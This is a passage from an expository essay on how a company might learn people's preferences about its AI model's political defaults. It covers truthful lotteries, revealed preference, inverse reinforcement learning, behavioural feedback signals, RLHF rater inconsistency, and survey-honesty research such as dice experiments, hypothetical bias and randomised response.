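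The two kinds of rule even share a formula for the expected payoff, with Ana's utilities in place of the forecaster's probabilities and the chances of winning in place of the rewards. Feige and Tennenholtz use this to convert any proper scoring rule with bounded scores into a truthful lottery. The main complication is that chances, unlike scores, have to add up to 1. They assign the leftover chance to Ana's least favorite option, which has zero utility, so the leftover chance can't affect her incentives.

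### Questions that ask for less

Often a company needs only one fact about a person's ranking, not all these numbers. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021), in *Constrained preference elicitation*, asked which facts a planner can learn while making honesty strictly best for everyone, however strong their preferences and whatever their attitude to risk. Making honesty strictly best is sometimes harder when the planner asks for less.

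The company can get Ana to name her favourite option honestly by giving her whatever she names. It can also get an honest complete ranking by drawing two options at random and giving her the one she ranked higher. But it can't reliably get an honest answer to "Is B your favourite, yes or no?"

To see why, suppose one user has utilities of 1 for V, 0.9 for B and 0 for R, and another has utilities of 0.2 for V, 0.9 for B and 1 for R. Asked whether B is their favourite, both should say no. Each answer leads to some lottery over the three defaults, so to reward honesty, the scheme must give both users a higher expected utility from the "no" lottery than from the "yes" lottery. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities, so the same must hold for a third user whose utilities are the average of theirs, which is 0.6 for V, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for R. The scheme therefore rewards her for saying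 that B is not her favourite, although it is.

The same three users show that the company can't ask which option someone ranks second. The first two rank B second, so the lottery for the answer "B" must suit both of them. It must then also suit the third, who ranks B first.

Asking which option Ana likes least works if she trusts the odds. The company gives her one of the other two with equal probability. If she dislikes R most but names V, she replaces V with R in the draw. The odds must be exactly equal, though, because someone who suspects that the draw favors one option may gain by lying. Azrieli and colleagues prove that when people may hold any view of the odds, a planner can learn only what they would pick from one or more menus. Even with trusted odds, a yes-or-no question works only if it amounts to a choice between two options, such as "Do you prefer B to V?" Many survey questions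 about values don't have this form.

### What full honesty costs

With three or more options, no rule can both reveal all of Ana's utilities and always give her the option she likes most, because her utilities for the other options would not affect what she gets. With n options, the spherical rule never gives any option a chance above 2/n, which is two thirds for three options and one fifth for ten. Feige and Tennenholtz think such lotteries are practical only for a small number of options, perhaps four.

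The company can reduce the waste by giving Ana her favourite 90 percent of the time and using the spherical rule for the rest. Her chance of getting B rises to 0.96. But she now loses less than 0.006 by exaggerating, instead of 0.057, so she has a tenth of the incentive to be careful about V. That incentive was small even under the pure spherical rule, where she loses 0.002 by reporting 0.5 for V instead of 0.6. Under the price list, she loses about three times as much by exaggerating as under the spherical rule, but she gets her favourite much less often.

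Ana may also regret her ratings. If the draw goes against her and she gets a month of refusals, she may wish she had rated V as highly as B, which would have ruled R out. Knowing that this would have been a mistake before the draw may not console her.

All of this assumes that Ana weighs options by their probabilities, as expected-utility theory requires. Suppose she instead gives small probabilities too much weight, following the last section's formula with the same setting of 0.6, and applies it to her chance of getting a given default or something better. Her best report for V is then almost 1, because the 2.7 percent chance of refusal bothers her so much that she gives up some of her chance of B to remove it. The company would conclude that she values B and V almost equally.

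Because utilities have no common unit, the company could not learn even from honest reports whether Ana cares more than Ben. A planner can rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) concede in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that this is "arguably ad hoc". Adding a cash prize to the options would express everyone's utilities in dollars, but it would also make the rich seem to care more, since a dollar means less to them.

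### Handing over a rule

The person must actually receive the winning option and be unable to swap it. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, studies trials in which people can abandon the treatment they draw, as some job seekers did in a French counselling experiment. Giving someone better odds of drawing the treatment she names as her favourite still makes it strictly best for her to answer truthfully. But no lottery can reliably elicit her ranking of the others, because some people will switch to their favourite whatever they draw, so their ranking of the rest doesn't affect what they end up with. If Ana can change the setting back or open a rival company's assistant, the company learns only her favourite.

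A company can meet this condition for tastes. Feige and Tennenholtz imagine an employer that wants to give all its staff gift certificates from the same chain of stores, to get a discount. It offers a few randomly chosen employees a responsive lottery over certificates from two chains and two sums of cash, and actually gives them what they win. It then uses their answers to choose the chain for everyone else. An AI company could likewise run lotteries over the settings on a few thousand users' own screens and use the results to choose the default for everyone else.

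The employees in the sample have no reason to lie as long as they don't care what their colleagues get. But Ana wants B for everyone, so she might accept a slightly worse lottery on her own screen to push the common default towards B. Even if she answered honestly, the company would learn only her taste, not her preference about the common rule.

To draw out Ana's preference about the rule itself, the company would have to offer the rule as the prize. It can install only one default, so it can't give Ana the result of her lottery and Ben the result of his. It could draw one respondent at random and let that person's lottery decide for everyone, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen study voting rules of this kind. Azrieli and colleagues prove that choosing one person's lottery at random in this way keeps honesty strictly best for each person. But if a million people respond, Ana's report has only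 a one in a million chance of affecting the default. Suppose the difference between the best and worst default is worth 10,000 dollars to her. Exaggerating would cost her 573 dollars if the company drew her name, but only about six hundredths of a cent on average.

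## Can values be read from behaviour instead of asked for?

A company that has trouble getting honest answers could watch what people do instead. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that needed no direct measure of utility. Under this approach, called revealed preference, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another shows that she likes the first at least as much.

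### What purchases can prove

Suppose Ana buys coffee and tea every week. In the first week, a coffee costs 1 dollar and a tea costs 2. She buys one coffee and two teas for 5 dollars, though two coffees and one tea would have cost only 4. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys two coffees and one tea for 5 dollars, though one coffee and two teas would now have cost only 4.

If Ana always prefers more to less, no utility function fits these two purchases. In the first week she could have bought the other basket and had a dollar left for another coffee, so the basket she chose must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, her second purchase implies the same basket has the lower utility.

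*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines the general condition, which also rules out longer loops. Her purchases must contain no chain of baskets in which she bought each one when she could have afforded the next, and bought the last when the first was strictly cheaper. Every shopper who maximizes an increasing utility function meets this condition. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite record of purchases contains no such loop, some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of it. A computer can easily check whether a record passes.

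Afriat's theorem does not identify Ana's utility function. Suppose she had bought the cheaper basket each week, paying 4 dollars when the other cost 5. Her purchases would then be consistent. If a is the number of coffees and b the number of teas, a utility equal to the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b explains both purchases and ranks the baskets equally. Adding 1 to a + 2b gives another function that fits just as well but ranks the first week's basket higher. Adding 1 to 2a + b instead ranks the second week's basket higher. Her purchases don't show which basket she prefers, because she never bought either one when she could have afforded the other.

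The theorem also assumes that she wants more. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any record of purchases could come from a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. Consistency also doesn't prove good judgement, since someone who misreads the same label every week can pass the test.

### What else goes into a choice

Suppose that every day Ana uses the version of the assistant that states its own view. She may like it best. She may wrongly believe that the balanced version is slower, or the company may have hidden the balanced version three menus down. Or she may have selected her current version by mistake and never noticed.

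Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker in which two opposite motives lead to the same move. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want his money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. Matching his bet is rational whether she wants to win or to lose.

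Computer scientists call the general task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the machine infers the reward function from someone's behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers at Google inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Recommendations based on these preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

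Even if people never make mistakes, their behaviour contains too little information to recover everything behind it. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, 20 probabilities describe what someone does, but it takes about 300 numbers to describe their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and their patience. Rawat and Rust explain that researchers make assumptions to supply the missing information. For example, they may assume that people's beliefs are correct, or that one action in each situation has a known reward, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous".

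A wrong assumption may go unnoticed until circumstances change. Suppose a driver always takes the coast road to the beach. One reward function rewards her only for arriving. Another also gives her a bonus for turning onto the coast road, then subtracts it when she reaches the beach. Both predict the same trips. If the council reroutes the road so that it no longer reaches the beach, the first predicts that she will stop taking it. The second may predict that she will keep taking it, since she would no longer lose the bonus. Observing her in sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity if she is rational.

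### The same behaviour with the opposite values

People are not reliably rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can learn about a person's values without knowing how irrational she is. They describe the person by a reward function, r, and a "planner", meaning whatever process turns her rewards into actions. The observer sees only the actions. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

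He still can't infer Ana's values. If she always picks the balanced summary, she may value it and choose rationally. She may also hate it and choose perversely, always taking what she likes least, in which case her reward function is the reverse of what her choices suggest. She may value nothing and act from habit. She may even be rational about politics and perverse about everything else, with only her non-political rewards reversed. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions) always connects the two. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

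We can't choose between these explanations by picking the simplest, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, because a rational Ana with reward r and a perverse Ana with reward minus r are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Changing a program that describes the rational Ana into one that describes the perverse Ana takes only two minus signs, which add a few characters.

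Some empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A full account of Ana's values and planning lets a computer work out her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. "She does all this and wants nothing" is hardly longer than that description. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account would be considerably longer, because it would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. Even if they are wrong, simplicity can't distinguish Ana's values from their exact opposite. Someone could design a programming language in which the true account is the shortest, but only if they already knew the true account.

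The observer can't rely on a cautious choice either. If he can't rule out any reward function, then whatever he does on Ana's behalf, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function.

### Adding assumptions about mistakes

Yet people routinely guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that do not come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people rarely work steadily against their own wishes, which would rule out the perverse Ana. The paper presents its result as a reason to look for a small set of such assumptions, not to give up.

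The assumptions have to be accurate, though. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to wrong rewards, and another that, when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the rewards. The paper proposes learning the link between rewards and behaviour from data, which requires examples of behaviour for which the rewards are already known. These are easy to get for a simulated robot, but for people, somebody would generally have to ask them what they value.

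Asking does help. If Ana says she pressed the wrong button in March, the company can discard months of misleading data. But the company then depends on her word, which it had hoped to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's judgements of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

A more common approach is to treat mistakes as random noise. Suppose Ana repeatedly faces the last section's choice between a month of the stated view, whose utility to her is 0.6, and a gamble between the balanced summary and refusal. Under the standard formula, she takes the sure month with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/s)), where d is the sure month's utility minus the gamble's expected utility and s measures how error-prone she is. If s is 0.1, she takes the sure month 73 percent of the time when the gamble has a 50 percent chance of the balanced summary, half the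 time when the chance is 60 percent, and 27 percent of the time when it is 70 percent. An analyst who sees enough of these choices can infer her utility for the stated view from the chance at which she picks each option equally often, and s from how quickly her choices change around that point.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, develop this method for choices between money lotteries. They cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice again pick the same option only about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Their method estimates the whole utility curve and the amount of noise together, assuming that the person dislikes risk and that her errors follow a particular bell-like distribution. They prove that the estimate approaches the true curve as choices accumulate, if the lotteries are suitable. They tested the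 method on a simulated decision-maker.

The noise is useful because people make more mistakes when they care less about the difference. But the formula assumes that Ana picks the better option more often than not, so it excludes the perverse reading without any evidence against it. It also treats steady errors as tastes, so if she tends to pick whichever option is at the top of the screen, the analyst will conclude that she likes that option.

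People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assume only that her average loss from not picking the best option shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her last choice, but no method reliably recovers her full reward function, because once she watches nothing but thrillers, comedies could be a close second or a distant one. If she keeps choosing noisily while her estimates improve, the observer can recover the rest of the function from how often she picks each kind. So a person who chooses without error eventually reveals only her favourite, like the people in the last section who could swap whatever they drew.

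### Clicks and conversations

AI companies have a practical reason to use behaviour, since few users volunteer an opinion. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1 to 3 percent for the share who give feedback such as a thumbs-up. Search engines have long learned from clicks, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, so there is nothing to click. The researchers therefore looked at mouse and eye movements, collecting 1,336 exchanges from 59 paid workers.

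What people do can also reveal their opinions more accurately than what they say. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, notes that a customer may politely thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing. It also warns that behaviour is a biased signal, so clicks are better evidence of which item someone preferred than of whether she thought it was good. A user who clicks the third search result may think it is better than the first two but still poor.

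Results with chatbots are mixed so far. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of real conversations for signs of what users thought of the answers, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of these reactions improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Meta has used such signals to train a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model. The team tried to predict five user reactions and kept two for selecting training examples, namely whether the user gave a thumbs-up and whether she continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. Seven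 of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, one of them by 19.4 percent on a measure of how much active users engaged.

Meta's stated goal was engagement, which continued chatting measures almost directly. Continued chatting is weaker evidence of what people value. Ana may keep typing because she is enjoying herself, the assistant has annoyed her, or it still hasn't answered her question. A system that learns from behaviour can also change that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they love the products.

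### Acting for the observer

Ana may also change her behaviour on purpose if she knows that the company is watching. Many people already avoid clicking on a video because they don't want to be shown more like it. Suppose Ana enjoys arguing with an opinionated assistant, and using the balanced summary instead for a month would be worth 20 cents less to her. But she would pay 10 dollars to make the balanced summary the default for everyone. If the company will set the default according to what people use, she gains by switching for the month whenever this has more than a 2 percent chance of changing the company's decision.

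To pretend, Ana would at least have to live with a month of summaries she doesn't want, whereas giving a false survey answer takes no such sacrifice. With millions of users, her chance of changing the decision would be tiny, and she probably wouldn't bother, though an organized campaign might. The underlying problem is that an observer has to know what someone is choosing between. Ana would be choosing a month of balanced summaries plus a small influence on the default, but the company would record only her choice of summaries. If it watched her secretly, she would have no reason to pretend, but only until she found out.

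### Users as annotators

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to use the choices people make while using a product, when nobody pays them to choose carefully. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which is better. The user knows what she wanted, but she may click on either answer to get on with her work. Cai and Li suggest taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. People who read the answers should then favour the stronger model's, while people who click at random will split evenly between the two.

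Let m be the share of comparisons in which attentive people would prefer the stronger model's answer. A user with attentiveness h, from 0 to 1, picks that answer with probability 1/2 + h(m − 1/2). If m is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model's answer 74 percent of the time gets an h of 1, and one who picks it 62 percent of the time gets 0.5. The company then trains its AI only on the choices of the more attentive users. In one test, keeping the most attentive 80 percent of users raised the new model's win rate against the original from 63 to 67 percent. Filtering gained nothing when both answers came from the same model.

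These tests used simulated users. Another AI model, which scores answers, stood in for an attentive person, and a coin flip stood in for a careless one. The main analysis also assumes that m is known and the same for everyone. Without that kind of information, a fully attentive user with an m of 0.6 looks exactly like a user with an h of 0.2 and an m of 1.

For anyone interested in values, the more serious assumption is that users differ only in effort. Suppose Ana reads every answer carefully and prefers the weaker model's plainer style half the time. The formula gives her an h of 0, the same as someone who flips a coin. If Ben prefers the weaker model 60 percent of the time, he looks even less attentive, though choosing at random would lead him to pick it only about half the time. This may do little harm on questions of fact, but on contested political questions the filter would discard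 sincere minorities and keep people who agree with the majority.

Cai and Li suggest sorting users into groups when the win rate varies, but the company would then have to distinguish unusual tastes from inattention. They also mention rewarding attentive users with points or badges. A user who wanted a badge would do best to choose the answer she guessed came from the stronger model, regardless of which answer she preferred.

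### Rules that nobody has lived under

Behaviour can sometimes help to evaluate a rule that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one might do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what Danes want from their cars under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most people better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. "Better off" here refers to people's preferences as car owners. Their purchases don't show whether Danes would think it fair to charge people more for living far from their work.

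The same is true of the assistant. Ana's use of her own settings is evidence of her taste, but she has never had a chance to choose between a country where every assistant gives its political opinions and one where none does. Her behaviour also doesn't reveal whether she thinks a company does wrong by nudging voters, because she could disapprove of the nudging and still use the company's assistant every day. She could cancel her subscription in protest, which would at least be a sacrifice, but unless she gave her reason, the company couldn't tell this from a cancellation over the price. It would have to ask her what she thinks of the rule.

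## How reliable are people's reports when nothing rewards honesty?

Asking Ana what she thinks of the rule takes little effort, and so does answering. Her answer can mislead the company in two ways. She may never have thought about how an assistant should handle politics, and make something up because somebody asked. Or she may know what she wants and say something else. A reward for honesty might stop her from lying, but it wouldn't help if she had no opinion to report.

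### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared what the same Americans had told interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electricity to private business, a person's earlier answer hardly helped predict her later one. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the changes would have built up and the answers four years apart would have agreed less. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random.

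Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review the work that followed Converse and explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change its results dramatically. But Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions draw unsteady answers even from people with steady opinions.

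Other people have some basis for a preference but work it out only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the long shot. People also choose differently when told that 90 percent of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10 percent die.

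### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two collections of ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful requests to an AI model are, from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

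These figures exaggerate the problem. In more than half of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two replies were not identical, so one may have been better. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the requests differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, both questions were about gaining children's trust online, but they concerned different age groups.

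A stricter search of PRISM left 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model. One person scored a polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, and one to be a real but unsettled opinion. They attributed the other four to confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a reply that just repeated the user's words.

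The researchers classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. These cases are less worrying because people don't need a view about a greeting. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, and the researchers classed three of them as constructed preferences and none as non-attitudes. For instance, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She could have seen the reply as either balanced or evasive. This part of the study is therefore little help in estimating how many people have no opinion on contested questions, though it does suggest that people's opinions on them shift.

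The three PluriHarms pairs with the same request in different words are a cleaner test of framing. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical terms. Across all raters, the average score was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other.

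According to the paper's abstract, dropping the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The abstract also gives a shift of over 13 points in average ratings, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

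The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters at a time. The verdicts on 17 requests differed from those of the full group when the five came from the more consistent half, and the verdicts on 11 differed when they came from the other half. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6 percent. Some close verdicts would probably have flipped whichever raters the simulation left out.

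"Consistent" also has a special meaning in this analysis, describing a rater whose scores within one theme, such as self-harm, vary little compared with her scores in general. A rater who gives 20 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for instructions therefore looks less consistent than one who gives every request about self-harm a 90, even though the first rater is drawing a sensible distinction. The more consistent raters were also stricter on average, so a developer who kept only them would get a stricter model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve the model.

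Consistency checks can't detect when people understand a question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Both can answer consistently, so a company that averages their scores may not notice that it is combining answers to two different questions.

### Why a reward can't create a preference

A reward for honesty would not have helped the person who scored "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, because she probably had nothing to report. The responsive lotteries described earlier have the same limit. If Ana doesn't care which default she gets, every lottery is worth the same to her, so she has no reason to choose one report over another.

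If Ana makes up her mind on the spot, the lottery still gives her a reason to report what she thinks at that moment. On Monday, after an irritating refusal, she puts the stated view (V) at 0.6 and reports that. On Friday, after reading about political bias in AI models, she puts it at 0.2 and reports that. Both reports are honest, but the company still doesn't know which number to use. It could pay her for giving the same answer twice, but then she could earn the money by repeating Monday's answer even if her view had changed.

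The bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic used show this happening with real money. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with payments, suspecting that the reversals would disappear once people had a reason to be careful. But people who chose the safer bet still priced the long shot higher, even though the experimenters used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to elicit prices, which makes it best to name an honest one.

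Rewards can make raters more attentive, so they may help with those who skim. If someone's answers vary, the company could also ask the question several times in different words and average the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one option in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that a model could reasonably learn. They object to treating every variable answer this way, because some people have no preference to measure, and others are responding to the wording or order of the options.

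### How much do people lie?

Lies about values are hard to study because nobody else can see the truth. Researchers can more easily study lies about dice. In an experiment that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but a large group of honest people should report each number about equally often.

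*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type and found that people "lie surprisingly little". The more than 44,000 participants, in 47 countries, gave up on average about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a coin toss paid a dollar for heads and nothing for tails, people who cared only about money would collect a dollar each, and an honest group would average 50 cents. The average in these studies corresponds to 62 cents. Higher stakes hardly changed this, even when participants could gain as much as 50 dollars.

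Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments to find out why. Participants lied less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could check it later. As the true share of winning draws rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of losers who falsely claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim looks less suspicious when winning is common. The researchers conclude that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

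These experiments test honesty by comparing reports with the known odds of the dice, but there is no such benchmark for values. It is uncertain how far the results apply to values. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six knows that she is lying, whereas Ana could tell herself that rating V at 0 instead of 0.6 is just making her point. No rating she gives would be improbable enough to arouse suspicion. If she cares how she looks, she may give the answer she thinks a decent person would give, whether or not she agrees with it.

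### Saying and paying

Environmental economists have long had to ask people how much they would pay for things they can't buy, such as the survival of a rare species. They worry about hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. In the median comparison, the stated value was 1.35 times the actual one, and in a few the gap was much larger. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two.

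Some of the gap between stated values and behaviour is honest error, since people can easily forget their other expenses when the money is imaginary. The direction of the gap also varies. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) cites a very large review in which survey values were on average somewhat lower than values inferred from people's behaviour. It argues that the results depend on whether and how people think their answers could change anything.

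An experiment at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, tested this. Groups of visitors voted on whether every member should pay 10 dollars for a ticket stub from the game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke a world record. In some groups, a majority for "yes" was binding. In others, the experimenter rolled a die after the vote to decide whether it would count. In still others, the experimenter said from the start that the question was hypothetical. In two more groups, a majority for "yes" guaranteed everyone a stub, and the die decided whether they had to pay for it.

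| What happened if a majority voted yes | Number of voters | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid and got a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% chance of paying and getting a stub, otherwise nothing | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% chance of paying and getting a stub, otherwise nothing | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% chance of paying and getting a stub, otherwise nothing | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing (hypothetical question) | 58 | 60.3% |
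| 80% chance of paying for the stub, otherwise free | 55 | 58.2% |
| 20% chance of paying for the stub, otherwise free | 49 | 71.4% |

Someone who thinks the stub is worth 5 dollars should vote "no" if the vote might count and there is no free stub, because a "yes" can only make her more likely to pay 10 dollars for it. This is true whether the chance that the vote counts is 20 or 100 percent, and the share voting "yes" did hardly change with the odds. When the question is hypothetical, any answer serves her equally well, and more people said "yes". If a majority for "yes" would give her an 80 percent chance of a free stub and otherwise make her pay 10 dollars, she would pay 2 dollars on average for something worth 5. She should then vote "yes", although she would never choose to pay 10 dollars for the stub, and many people apparently reasoned this way.

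So people seem to answer honestly when their answer might matter and honesty serves them, and to distort their answers when lying serves them better. However, the groups were small, and the difference between the hypothetical and real votes was only moderately significant. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time.

### Believing that a survey matters

Most surveys fall between these cases, because officials may read the results but nobody says how they will use them. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, studied this situation with 220 people in Quebec. Each person voted yes or no on 12 tree-planting projects, each with a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to a real project that participants would have to pay for. The fourth group heard only that the results would go to a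 government agency.

For a typical project, people in the real-money group with the clearest rules were willing to pay $45.05 on average, while people in the fourth group were willing to pay $59.63, about a third more. After voting, participants said how much they believed the authorities would take their choices into account. In the fourth group, 30 of the 55 people answered "moderately" or more. When only those 30 were counted, the fourth group's votes no longer differed significantly from the votes of the people who might have to pay.

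This is encouraging, but 30 people are too few to rule out a sizeable gap. The researchers also didn't assign the beliefs at random, and people who trust the authorities may value trees differently from people who don't. Besides, the study compares group averages. One group's answers agreed with another group's paid votes, which would be unlikely if most people were exaggerating, but this can't show that any particular person was honest. Vossler and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for "a hotly debated topic" on which people have entrenched political views, and the company's question about its assistant is such a topic.

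Someone who takes a survey seriously may still understate her values if she doubts that the authorities will deliver. Sun proposes in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* that a risk-neutral person states her true value multiplied by the chance she assigns to delivery. If Ana would pay 10 dollars for a balanced default but thinks the company has only a 40 percent chance of building one that works, she offers 4 dollars. Analysts often discard very low answers as protests, but on this account such answers are reasonable.

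Telling Ana that her answer counts gives her a reason to think about it. If she is voting "yes" or "no" on a single proposal, telling her this gives her no reason to lie. But if the company averages the numbers people give three defaults, it also reminds her that she can help her favourite by exaggerating.

### Reducing the temptation to lie

Surveyors who can't reward honesty can try to make lying less attractive or help people judge more carefully. The simplest approach is a warning script, known as cheap talk, which is used in many surveys of what people would pay. Surveyors use it to explain hypothetical bias and ask respondents to answer as if the money were real. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019) covers 67 studies and finds that these scripts reduce stated values by about 20 percent on average, which brings the average closer to what people pay.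 But the warning may also lead people who were already accurate to lower their numbers, so a better average doesn't prove that anyone became more honest.

Anonymity lets Ana admit to an unpopular view without worrying about what the company or her friends will think, but it may also make lying easier. Participants in Abeler and colleagues' experiments were more honest when someone could check what they had drawn, even though the experimenters couldn't learn who they were. Anonymity also doesn't stop Ana from rating V at 0 to defeat it.

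Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people even if someone sees their answers. In one version, Ana tosses a coin in private before answering a question such as "Would you want the assistant to favour your party?" She answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails, whatever she thinks. A "yes" then reveals little about her, but the company can still estimate the overall share. If 65 percent of people say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of people would want the assistant to favour their party. Because the coin adds noise, the company in this example would need about four times as many respondents to match the precision of honest answers to a direct question.

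A few researchers have checked randomised response against the truth. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an anti-abortion amendment to its constitution. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro later asked people there how they had voted and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions badly underestimated the vote against the amendment, while randomised response came much closer. This tested the honesty of the group as a whole on a moral question, but it was possible only because an official count existed. The vote was also already over, whereas someone who wants to influence a future decision can ignore the coin and give whichever answer helps her side.

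Deliberation is meant for people whose opinions are unsettled. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other issues, using briefing papers and experts. Participants filled in the same questionnaire before and after, as did a control group that stayed at home. On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. These results could not show whether the later answers were more honest, or whether some people had adopted the views of the strangers they had met. To find out whether deliberation turns passing opinions into settled ones, researchers would have to ask the same people again months later and in different words.

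Behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose a rule before they learn what position they will have under it, which takes away a selfish person's reason to favour one rule over another. Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied this idea to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). In one version, participants played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had much denser woods than others. They chose whether an AI assistant would maximize the group's total harvest, mainly by helping players with dense woods, or prioritize the worst-off.

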